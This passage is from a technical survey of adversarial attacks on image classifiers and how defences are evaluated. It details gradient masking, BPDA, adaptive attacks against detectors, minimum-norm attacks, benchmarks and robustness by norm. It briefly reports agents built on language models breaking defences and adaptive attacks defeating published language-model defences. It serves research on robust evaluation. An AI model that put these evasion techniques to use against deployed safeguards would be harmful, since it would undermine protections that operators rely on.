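| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

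Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value x with a row of digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 when x passes a threshold, so it has no useful derivative. On the backward pass, the new attack replaced the k-th digit with max(x − k/10, 0). (Athalye and colleagues write that rounding this value down recovers the digit, but it must be rounded up, since 0.66 − 0.1 = 0.56 rounds down to 0.) In the original evaluation, adversarial examples transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack had left it at 80%, which was already a clue that the defence was misleading the attack.

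The original tests of stochastic activation pruning, which switches off parts of the network at random, used only a one-step attack. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%. Random defences also make a successful attack harder to define, because an image may fool the network on one try and not on the next. Even when an image had to fool the network ten times out of ten to count as a success, accuracy was below 10% for activation pruning and 0% for random resizing.

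Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so the defence would fail if it always found the closest image. In practice its search is imperfect, which spoils many of these examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

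Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not invalidate their claims. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%. Uesato and colleagues had reached similar results for PixelDefend, random resizing and adversarial training, so the failures are unlikely to have come from a quirk of one attack.

### Adding a detector to the loss

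A defence can also leave the classifier unchanged and reject inputs that look suspicious. Running the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack for more steps doesn't help against this kind of defence, because the attack's loss has no term for the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used modified versions of their L2 attack against ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose such detectors.

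One method, kernel density estimation, compares the features in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. It gives the image a score K, which is high if the features are similar, and rejects images with low scores. Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their objective:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ( f(x + δ) + max(−log K(x + δ) − m, 0) )

The constant m is the median of −log K over the training images. If m is 3 and an altered image has a value of 5, the new penalty is 2. At 3 or below, the penalty is zero because the image looks at least as normal as half the training data. The attack runs in two stages so that each can use its own c. It first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then starts from that example with the full objective.

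For detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner turned "adversarial" into one more class. If the detector's score D is positive for suspicious images, the extra class gets the logit

(1 + D) · maxᵢ Zᵢ

Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 5. If D is 0.4, the extra class has a logit of 7, which is now the largest, so the system rejects the image. If D is −0.4, the extra class has a logit of only 3, so the system doesn't reject it. This works only while the largest ordinary logit is positive. The original attack can then run on the enlarged list of classes without further changes.

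The next table compares what happened when the attack ignored the detector with the mean L2 distance once the attack took it into account.

| Detection method | Dataset | Attack ignores the detector | Distance without defence | Distance with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
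| Separate network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density estimation | MNIST | detected | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | 2.05 | no increase |

High detection rates against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector are therefore weak evidence of security. On harder data, some methods failed even against such an attacker. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples had a higher density score than the originals 80% of the time. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of real digits are almost always exactly 0, and typical attacks change them slightly.

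The dropout method switches off random parts of the network, classifies the image many times and rejects it if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the extra-class method, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The measure of disagreement depends on probabilities, so once again no single c suited the whole search. They then removed the detector from the objective and averaged the ordinary loss over many fixed versions of the network, because the detector finds no disagreement if every version returns the target class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The first attempt was already adaptive, but if they had stopped there, they would have reported a working defence.

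Dropout was the only method they did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it increased the distance about fivefold, to 1.1, though the changes were still invisible. They also call its 3.68 on MNIST the largest distance for any defence, but their own figure for kernel density estimation is larger.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 most new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether those attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), no two based on the same idea. They chose before knowing the results, but they aimed for variety, so the study can't show what share of all published defences would fail.

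For each defence, they read the paper and code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, and tested the guess. Then they wrote a simpler loss and improved the attack until it worked. All thirteen defences were weaker than first reported. The table covers the eight with comparable accuracies on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of about 8/255 unless noted.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original kind of attack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
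|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% (budget 0.031) |
| Replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
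| Asymmetrical adversarial training, separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

The faults were often simple. The ensemble diversity paper had used an attack with ten steps that were too small. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Restarts and a different type of attack lowered it further. The network with error-correcting codes took the logarithm of the output of an exponential function, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The attack on this network removed both operations and used the Carlini–Wagner margin.

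The circumvented defences had very different outcomes. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but nearly all of that came from the underlying adversarially trained network, which had 42.5% on its own. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, seems to have made its network slightly robust, since the classifier kept about 10% accuracy without the reconstruction step or any adversarial training.

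Two of the remaining five defences were detectors for altered images. One adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the logits shift too much. This can expose minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, because their examples lie just across a class boundary and noise easily pushes them back. PGD has the opposite problem, because it produces examples with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took an unaltered image xₜ from another class and minimised ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖², so that the altered image had ordinary logits for its new label. With EOT added, this fooled the classifier every time and reduced the detection rate from 71.4% to 0%. For the other detector, a search between the original image and a confident adversarial example reduced both accuracy and detection to 0%.

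A defence against L0 attacks on MNIST was claimed to have over 75% accuracy when the attacker could change 55 pixels. When the gradient included the defence, the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network. The other two defences were a classifier built on generative models and a detector for altered speech. The classifier failed on every CIFAR-10 image, and the detector raised the necessary distortion only from 41 to 46 units out of 65,536.

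### One defence in detail

An ordinary network layer sets negative values to zero. In k-winners-take-all, each layer instead keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k at 2, the values (5.0, 3.1, 3.0, 1.0) become (5.0, 3.1, 0, 0). If a slight change to the image raises the third value to 3.2, the output becomes (5.0, 0, 3.2, 0). If the next layer subtracts the third value from the second, its result jumps from 3.1 to −3.2, and the gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump. The designers deliberately made gradients useless in this way, and reported accuracies of 13.1% without adversarial training and 50.0% with it.

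Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in the original evaluation. It included no direct attack that uses the network's outputs instead of its gradients. Its transfer attacks used a separately trained copy of the network, which may differ greatly from the original internally, and such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts. The evaluation also used the L2 forms of the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks but scored them on an L∞ budget.

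They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss in a random direction close to an image. It was flat for a short distance, jumped, and was flat again, even though the largest change on the plot was only 0.1%. A gradient describes only one of the many flat pieces that an attack must cross to reach an adversarial example.

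So they estimated the slope over a wider area. At each step, the attack evaluated 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, in pairs x + δ and x − δ, with a standard deviation of 8/255. In essence, such an estimate is

g = average of [ loss(x + δ, y) − loss(x − δ, y) ] · δ / (2σ²)

If a loss is 0 for pixel values below 0.3 and 1 above, its gradient at 0.25 is 0. But with a δ of 0.1, the loss is 1 at 0.35 and 0 at 0.15, so the finite-difference estimate correctly points upwards. The formula printed in the paper averages gradients at the altered copies instead of differences in loss, so it would miss the jumps. It also doesn't match the surrounding text, which describes an attack that queries the network and uses finite differences.

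After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. The attack used about two million evaluations per image, while AutoAttack's Square Attack used 5,000. This difference may explain much of the gap between 0.16% and 18.50%.

The result is also far below what adversarial training achieves alone. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net reduced the benefit of adversarial training too. In all three cases, gradient masking probably weakened the attack that generated the training examples, so the network never learned to resist strong attacks.

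### Signs that an evaluation has gone wrong

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | The iterative attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably got stuck |
| An attack without access to the network does better than a white-box attack | Extra information should not make an attack worse |
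| An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on less than 100% of images | With a large enough change, any classifier can be fooled |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none | A directed search should beat guessing |
| A much larger budget barely raises the success rate | The larger region contains everything in the smaller one, and more |

Several of the thirteen defences showed such signs. The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image flat grey. The paper presented the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, although the curve should have fallen much further. But the absence of warning signs proves little. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear signs in the evaluation of the noise-based detector, which they then evaded completely.

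Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in 2019. It begins with a precise threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, no experiment can refute the claim that a defence works. A defence may keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. For example, a defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each image, but not a fixed random vector it adds to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtraction.

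Testers should next run adaptive attacks on the complete defence, with a loss that suits it, because existing attacks and their settings were tuned on other networks. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The 2017 detector study included tests with such an attacker only to show that some methods failed even then. Its authors regret not having made this explicit, and discourage others from citing the study to justify assuming an unaware attacker. Testers should also avoid relying on the attack that generated the training examples, since the network may have learned to resist that particular attack.

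A failed attack may contain a bug. The checklist recommends trying any new attack on an undefended network and on defences that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure on the new defence is not evidence that the defence is robust. For the same reason, testers should remove parts of the defence one at a time, and check that the attack works when they hold the random numbers fixed or add the non-differentiable step to an undefended network.

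Papers should report a defence's accuracy without an attack, because a defence that misclassifies many unaltered images may be useless in practice. For a detector, they should report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at different thresholds, because rejecting every image would catch every attack. Authors should also release their code and trained networks, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they did attacking them.

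### Can adaptive attacks be standardised?

If every defence faces a different attack, the scores partly measure how much skill and time went into each attack. A defence could then outrank a better one because it is more tedious to analyse. A fixed test such as AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, and anyone can repeat it.

Tramèr and colleagues reply that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors.

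Attack results are easier to reproduce than to compare. An altered image that fools the network does so no matter how the attacker found it, so others can check it in seconds. The team published its code, and the creators of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed that the attacks worked. Comparing defences is harder because each score is an upper bound on robustness, and some bounds are much closer to the true value than others. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed test for a first ranking and an adaptive attack before accepting that a new defence works.

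Tramèr and colleagues also claim that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. Their argument is convincing for fixed procedures, but less so for a program that can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 54% and 21% respectively. These results are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but they show that success on clean exercises does not guarantee success on researchers' original code.

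Evaluating defences may have become harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models deals with less clearly defined goals than research on small image changes. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published language-model defences, although most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero.

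### The same problem in privacy research

Gradient masking still inflates the measured robustness of image classifiers, as it did for the 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere". It also affects related fields that test defences with gradient-based attacks.

In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face recognition network tries to reconstruct the face of a person in its training data. The attack searches the faces that an image generator can produce for one that the network assigns to that person. A separate classifier then judges whether the reconstruction is recognisable. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) point out that researchers usually test defences with the same loss and step size, even when a defence changes the gradients.

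They tested nine defences, an undefended network and three networks trained with standard techniques. They made two small changes to the attack, using a different loss and a learning rate ten times as high. One version of the loss uses a label of about 1.05 for the target person and slightly negative labels for everyone else. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is then still about −0.05 when the target's probability reaches 1. With an ordinary label of 1, it would be zero.

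On FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity faces, adapting the attacks raised the share of reconstructions that matched the target from 10.5% to 69.2% for NegLS, a defence that suppresses gradients. The share rose from 40.1% to 87.3% for Trap-MID and from 15.1% to 45.9% for TL-DMI. It also rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for the undefended network, so part of the increase reflects a better attack in general. Relative to the undefended network, NegLS had appeared to prevent almost nine in ten successful reconstructions, but it prevented fewer than three in ten under the adapted attacks.

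The classifier used to evaluate the reconstructions can also give misleading results. For one adversarially trained network, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of them.

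## How strong must an attack be to fool the best defended networks today?

An attack can fail on a defended network because its search is poor or because its perturbation budget is too small. The Carlini–Wagner attack is now ten years old, and most of its computation goes into repeated runs to find the constant c, which balances distance against misclassification. Later minimum-norm attacks set this balance within a single run.

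### Searching without c

DDN, the L2 attack from *Decoupling Direction and Norm*, limits the perturbation with an adjustable budget ε instead of a penalty term. At every step, it moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, then rescales the perturbation to a length of ε. It reduces ε slightly if the new image fools the network and increases it otherwise. ALMA and the two primal-dual attacks, PDGD and PDPGD, use a penalty, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, but they adjust its weight as the search proceeds.

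Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended DDN's idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Their attack, FMN, uses the correct class's lead over its best rival as its loss L, so L is negative once the network is wrong. It starts with δ and ε at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Compute L and its gradient g at the current image.
2. Update ε. If the attack has not found any adversarial example yet, set ε = ‖δ‖ + L / ‖g‖. If it has found one but the network classifies the current image correctly, multiply ε by 1 + γ. If the current image fools the network, record its distance if it is the smallest so far, multiply ε by 1 − γ, and never let ε exceed the smallest distance found.
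3. Move the image a distance α in the direction that lowers L.
4. If the perturbation is now larger than ε, project it back to size ε, then clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

The formula for ε in the second step is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to a flat boundary. For an L∞ attack, ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute gradients, because moving every pixel by ε changes a linear score by ε times that sum. Both γ and α shrink during the run. After step k of K, γ is

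γₖ = γ_K + ½ (γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk / K))

In Pintor and colleagues' tests, γ started at 0.05 or 0.3 and fell to 0.0001, so ε varied widely at first and hardly changed by the end.

Suppose the correct class leads by 1 − 5r − 5r² after a change of L2 length r in the best direction. At the original image the lead is 1 and the gradient has length 5, so the first estimate is ε = 0.2. At that distance the wrong class leads by 0.2, so FMN starts to reduce ε. With γ at 0.05 it tests 0.19, 0.1805 and 0.1715, which all fool the network, and then 0.1629, which does not. It then raises ε by 5% to 0.1710, which works. The true minimum is 0.1708, so FMN is within 0.2% of it after six steps, when Carlini and Wagner's attack would still be using its first value of c.

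Like DDN, FMN shortens a perturbation that is too long, but unlike DDN, it does not stretch one that is too short. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant stretching prevents a search from exploring in norms other than L2, especially the sparse ones. They compared FMN with earlier attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with 1,000 queries to the network and 10 to 16 settings or starting points for each image. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

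| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in L∞ (Mądry and colleagues) | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in L2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L∞ (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L∞ with extra unlabelled images | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
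| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack was at most 10% worse than FMN. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, its adversarial examples were 3.4 times as far from the original images as FMN's. On the undefended network, it needed 110 queries to come within 10% of its final distance, while FMN needed 16. Each query took about the same time for both attacks, so FMN was faster because it needed fewer queries.

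These runs used at most 250 steps for each value of c, compared with 10,000 in Carlini and Wagner's paper, so the comparison measures the attack's efficiency more than the best result it could reach. FMN also did worse than DDN on an MNIST network designed to be provably robust, with a median L2 distance of 0.94 compared with 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suspect that the loss on this network is flat around the original images, which would delay FMN's first steps.

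### Ranking attacks under a common limit

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the networks, settings and running times for the comparison, which gives their own attack an advantage. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this advantage by limiting 102 implementations of 20 attacks to 2,000 queries per image. Computing the network's output and computing a gradient each count as one query, so an ordinary attack, which does both at every step, can take 1,000 steps.

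AttackBench wraps each network in a program that counts an attack's queries. Once the attack reaches the query limit, the program returns correct classifications and zero gradients, so the search makes no further progress. The program also saves the closest adversarial example from the whole run, because some implementations return only their last image. A fixed-budget attack runs at ten budgets to find the smallest one that works for each image, all within the same query limit.

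To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues draw the robustness curve it produces and compare it with the best known curve, which uses the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let A be the area under the attack's curve and A* the area under the best known curve. Both areas run up to ε₀, the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. With ρ as the network's accuracy without an attack,

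optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%. One that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

The five images from the first section have best distances of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0. The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For these images, A* is 0.94, ε₀ is 2.0 and ρ is 0.8, so ρε₀ is 1.6. An attack whose distances are all 25% too large has an area of 1.075 and scores (1.6 − 1.075) / (1.6 − 0.94), or about 80%.

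Now suppose the most robust image has a best distance of 10 instead of 2. The same attack, still 25% off on every image, scores 97.5%. A single very robust image can therefore push all the scores towards 100%, so a score of 97% does not mean an attack's distances are within 3% of the best.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks are not among the five best in any norm on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The best attacks on CIFAR-10 are σ-zero in L0 (98.4%), PDPGD in L1 (93.2%), DDN in L2 (92.9%) and the targeted version of APGD in L∞ (97.6%). Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not affect the step, and most reduce the step size as they go. Few use Adam, the optimiser Carlini and Wagner chose.

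The L2 attack does much better on some networks than on others, and the results depend heavily on who programmed it. These are its optimality scores, in per cent, on the five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Implementation | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
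| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 |
| Best of all attacks | 98.9 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

The best version, from the Adversarial Library, averages 81.8%, about 11 points behind DDN. The versions' results differ partly because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so each step uses two gradient queries instead of one and the attack reaches the query limit after fewer steps.

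Other attacks also score differently depending on the implementation. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the Toolbox version about 26%, because the Toolbox version uses its queries on five random starts for every budget instead of one. In L∞ on ImageNet, the Adversarial Library's APGD scored 97% and the original 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues found that these two versions used different loss functions.

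The L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack is among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 62.5%, just below FGSM's 62.9%. The Adversarial Library's implementation scored 94.9% on the network trained with generated images but only 0.6% on the one with confidence-calibrated training. It fooled the second network on every image, but almost always with a far larger change than the best attack needed.

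The 2,000-query limit puts Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage. Most implementations run up to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the runs to fit the whole search within the limit. With nine values of c, this leaves about 110 steps for each, far fewer than the 1,000 with which Carlini and Wagner usually got close to the optimum. AttackBench includes no run at the original length, so its ranking shows only how the attack performs with little computation.

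The limit does not explain everything. On the undefended network, the Torchattacks version stopped after 201 steps on average and still scored about 30 points lower than the other versions that compute one gradient per step. Its fixed c is a more likely reason than the limit. On the network with generated images, the best defended of the five, three of the shortened versions came within about four points of the best attack.

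### A combination of newer attacks

No single attack in AttackBench scored 100% on average, so a combination should do better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built combinations from seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs, much as FMN does. They left out the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each attack could also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and all except DDN and ALMA could run from five random starting points.

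They tested 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. They used 17 of the networks to decide how to divide the queries among the attacks, and the other 13 as a test. The program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack adds the most optimality per query, until it has used a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

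A good attack can still be redundant. DDN had the highest L2 score on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, but the program assigned it no queries. In the largest L2 combination, PDGD received 6,100 of the 12,000 queries, ALMA received 3,000, and the new version of APGD received the rest.

The next table compares this largest combination with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The usual budgets are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

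| Comparison | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimality of AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Mean optimality of the combination | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the combination was at least as good over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Networks where it was at least as good at the usual budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean robust accuracy at the usual budget, relative to AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

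The combination is clearly better in L2. In L∞, the norm for which researchers have tuned attacks the most, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the usual budget. AutoAttack's lower score over the whole curve may be partly due to how the curve was measured, since AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and Scionis and colleagues had to draw straight lines between its results at ten budgets.

AutoAttack needs fewer queries for a single budget. On the 13 networks it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image in L∞, because it stops on an image once one attack succeeds. The combination uses up to 12,000 but produces the whole curve. A tester can also start with 4,000 queries and stop there if a new defence already looks worse than an established one tested with all 12,000, because further queries cannot improve the new defence's result.

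Optimality is measured against the best known curve, which consists of results from the same pool of attacks, so a score of 99.6% does not mean that the combination nearly reached the true minimum distances. If the closest adversarial example to an image is at distance 0.5 and every attack in the pool stops at 2.0, they all score 100% on that image. Something similar probably happened in AttackBench, where APGD scored 95.8% in L2 on the k-winners-take-all network, although Tramèr and colleagues had shown that such networks mislead gradient attacks.

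Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks with full access to the network and cannot properly test defences that mask gradients. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack could only lower the best known curve, though its AttackBench scores suggest that it would seldom find the closest adversarial example. Only a proof can show how much lower the curve could go.

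Good attacks get nearly the same results on the best defended networks. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, and both AutoAttack and the combination left 67.8% of images correctly classified with perturbations of up to 8/255. On a network by Cui and colleagues, the results were 67.8% and 67.9%. A better search of the same kind would probably cause few additional errors on these networks, so an attacker who wants many more needs larger perturbations.

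### Scores at the usual budgets

Current scores on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, show how often AutoAttack fails at the usual budgets. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞, where an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, *Auto-ART* (2026) gives a robust accuracy of 70.69% for a network by Wang and colleagues. The attack therefore fails on about seven images in ten. The record is higher, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that group's network fifth on the leaderboard and one by Bartoldson and colleagues first.

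*VanillaBench* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 95.51% accuracy without an attack and 87.28% under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. The attack adds only about 8 points of error, even though its budget is almost three times the mean distance at which Carlini and Wagner fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, *VanillaBench* reports a network whose accuracy falls from 78.80% to 62.12%.

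Both of these networks use MeanSparse, a modification that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. This can create flat regions where an attack gets no gradient, so checking these two scores with an adaptive attack matters more than for most networks. *RobustBench* invites outside testers to submit adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated a network's robustness.

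### What happens at larger budgets

Pintor and colleagues' median distances show how quickly accuracy can fall beyond the usual budget. They assign a distance of 0 to any image the network already gets wrong, so the median is the budget at which robust accuracy drops to 50%. The last column of the table uses the smallest median that any of their attacks found.

| Network | Robust accuracy at the usual budget | Budget that leaves 50% |
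|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training in L∞ (Mądry and colleagues) | 88.0% at 0.3 | 0.330 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in L2 | 87.6% at 1.5 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L∞ with extra unlabelled images | 59.5% at 8/255 | 0.040, or about 10/255 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L2 | 66.4% at 0.5 | 0.91 |

The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues loses 38 points of accuracy under attack when the perturbation budget grows by a tenth. It was trained on perturbations of up to 0.3, and its protection ends soon beyond that limit. The L2 networks decline more gradually. The budget has to grow by about two thirds to bring the L2 MNIST network down to 50% accuracy, and by about four fifths for the L2 CIFAR-10 network.

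The networks in the table date from 2017 to 2019. Today's leading CIFAR-10 networks still classify about 70% of images correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255, so an attack needs a larger perturbation to bring their accuracy down to 50% than it needs for the older L∞ network in the table. Their accuracy at 8/255 alone does not show how much larger.

The curves fall at different rates, so they can cross. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the network from Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, while one that Maini and colleagues trained on L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations has 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reverses. Wang's network is therefore the better choice against very small changes, but Maini's may be better against larger ones.

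Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank all the defences at ten budgets. In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. In L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of these moves may not matter much. Every network is close to its ordinary accuracy at very small budgets and close to zero at very large ones, so a handful of the 1,000 images can change the order.

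Scionis and colleagues use the area under the whole curve to rank networks without choosing a budget. They divide this area by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the largest distance any of the networks achieves for each image. The networks from Maini and Wang score almost the same in L2, at 60.4% and 59.5%.

The ranking also changes on ImageNet. The network with the highest L∞ accuracy at 4/255 (54.1%) ranks fourth by area, so its curve must lie below those of the three networks ahead of it over some other range of budgets. The area gives equal weight to equal ranges of ε, including large budgets that an attacker may never be able to use. Ranking by area is therefore also a choice about which changes matter, though a less visible one than picking 4/255.

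### Does robustness in L2 carry over to other norms?

Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to concentrate on L2, arguing that a defence that stops their L2 attack will stop their other attacks too. This holds for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack in every round, at least when the defence makes the search itself fail.

The claim is much weaker for a defence that withstands perturbations up to a certain size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if no L2 perturbation of up to 0.5 fools a network, no L∞ perturbation of up to 0.5 / √3072 does either. That bound is 0.009, or 2.3 levels out of 255, far below the usual L∞ budget of 8 levels. In L0, the guarantee does not cover changing even one value by more than 0.5.

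The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under Scionis and colleagues' 12,000-query combinations. Figures are comparable only within a column, because a budget of 12 in L1 is not equivalent to one of 0.5 in L2.

| Network | Norm used in training | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | L2 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 30.1 |
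| Rade and colleagues | L2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Rade and colleagues | L∞ | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | L∞ | 10.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Maini and colleagues | L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| Zhong and colleagues | L0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

Testing the networks from Engstrom and Wang only in L2 would show almost no difference between them, at 70.4% and 70.3%. But Wang's network is ahead by nearly 38 points in L∞, and Engstrom's is ahead by 17 points in L1.

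Failure in L2 also doesn't mean that a network will fail in every norm. The network from Zhong and colleagues is almost defenceless in the table's three norms, but it has the largest area under its L0 curve of all 20 networks.

A network's L2 results predict its results in some norms better than in others. The five CIFAR-10 networks with the largest areas in L2 are all among the top six in L1, but they rank between 12th and 17th of 20 in L∞. On ImageNet, three networks by Singh and colleagues are near the top in all four norms. All ten ImageNet networks were adversarially trained in L∞, so this comparison cannot show how the choice of training norm affects robustness.

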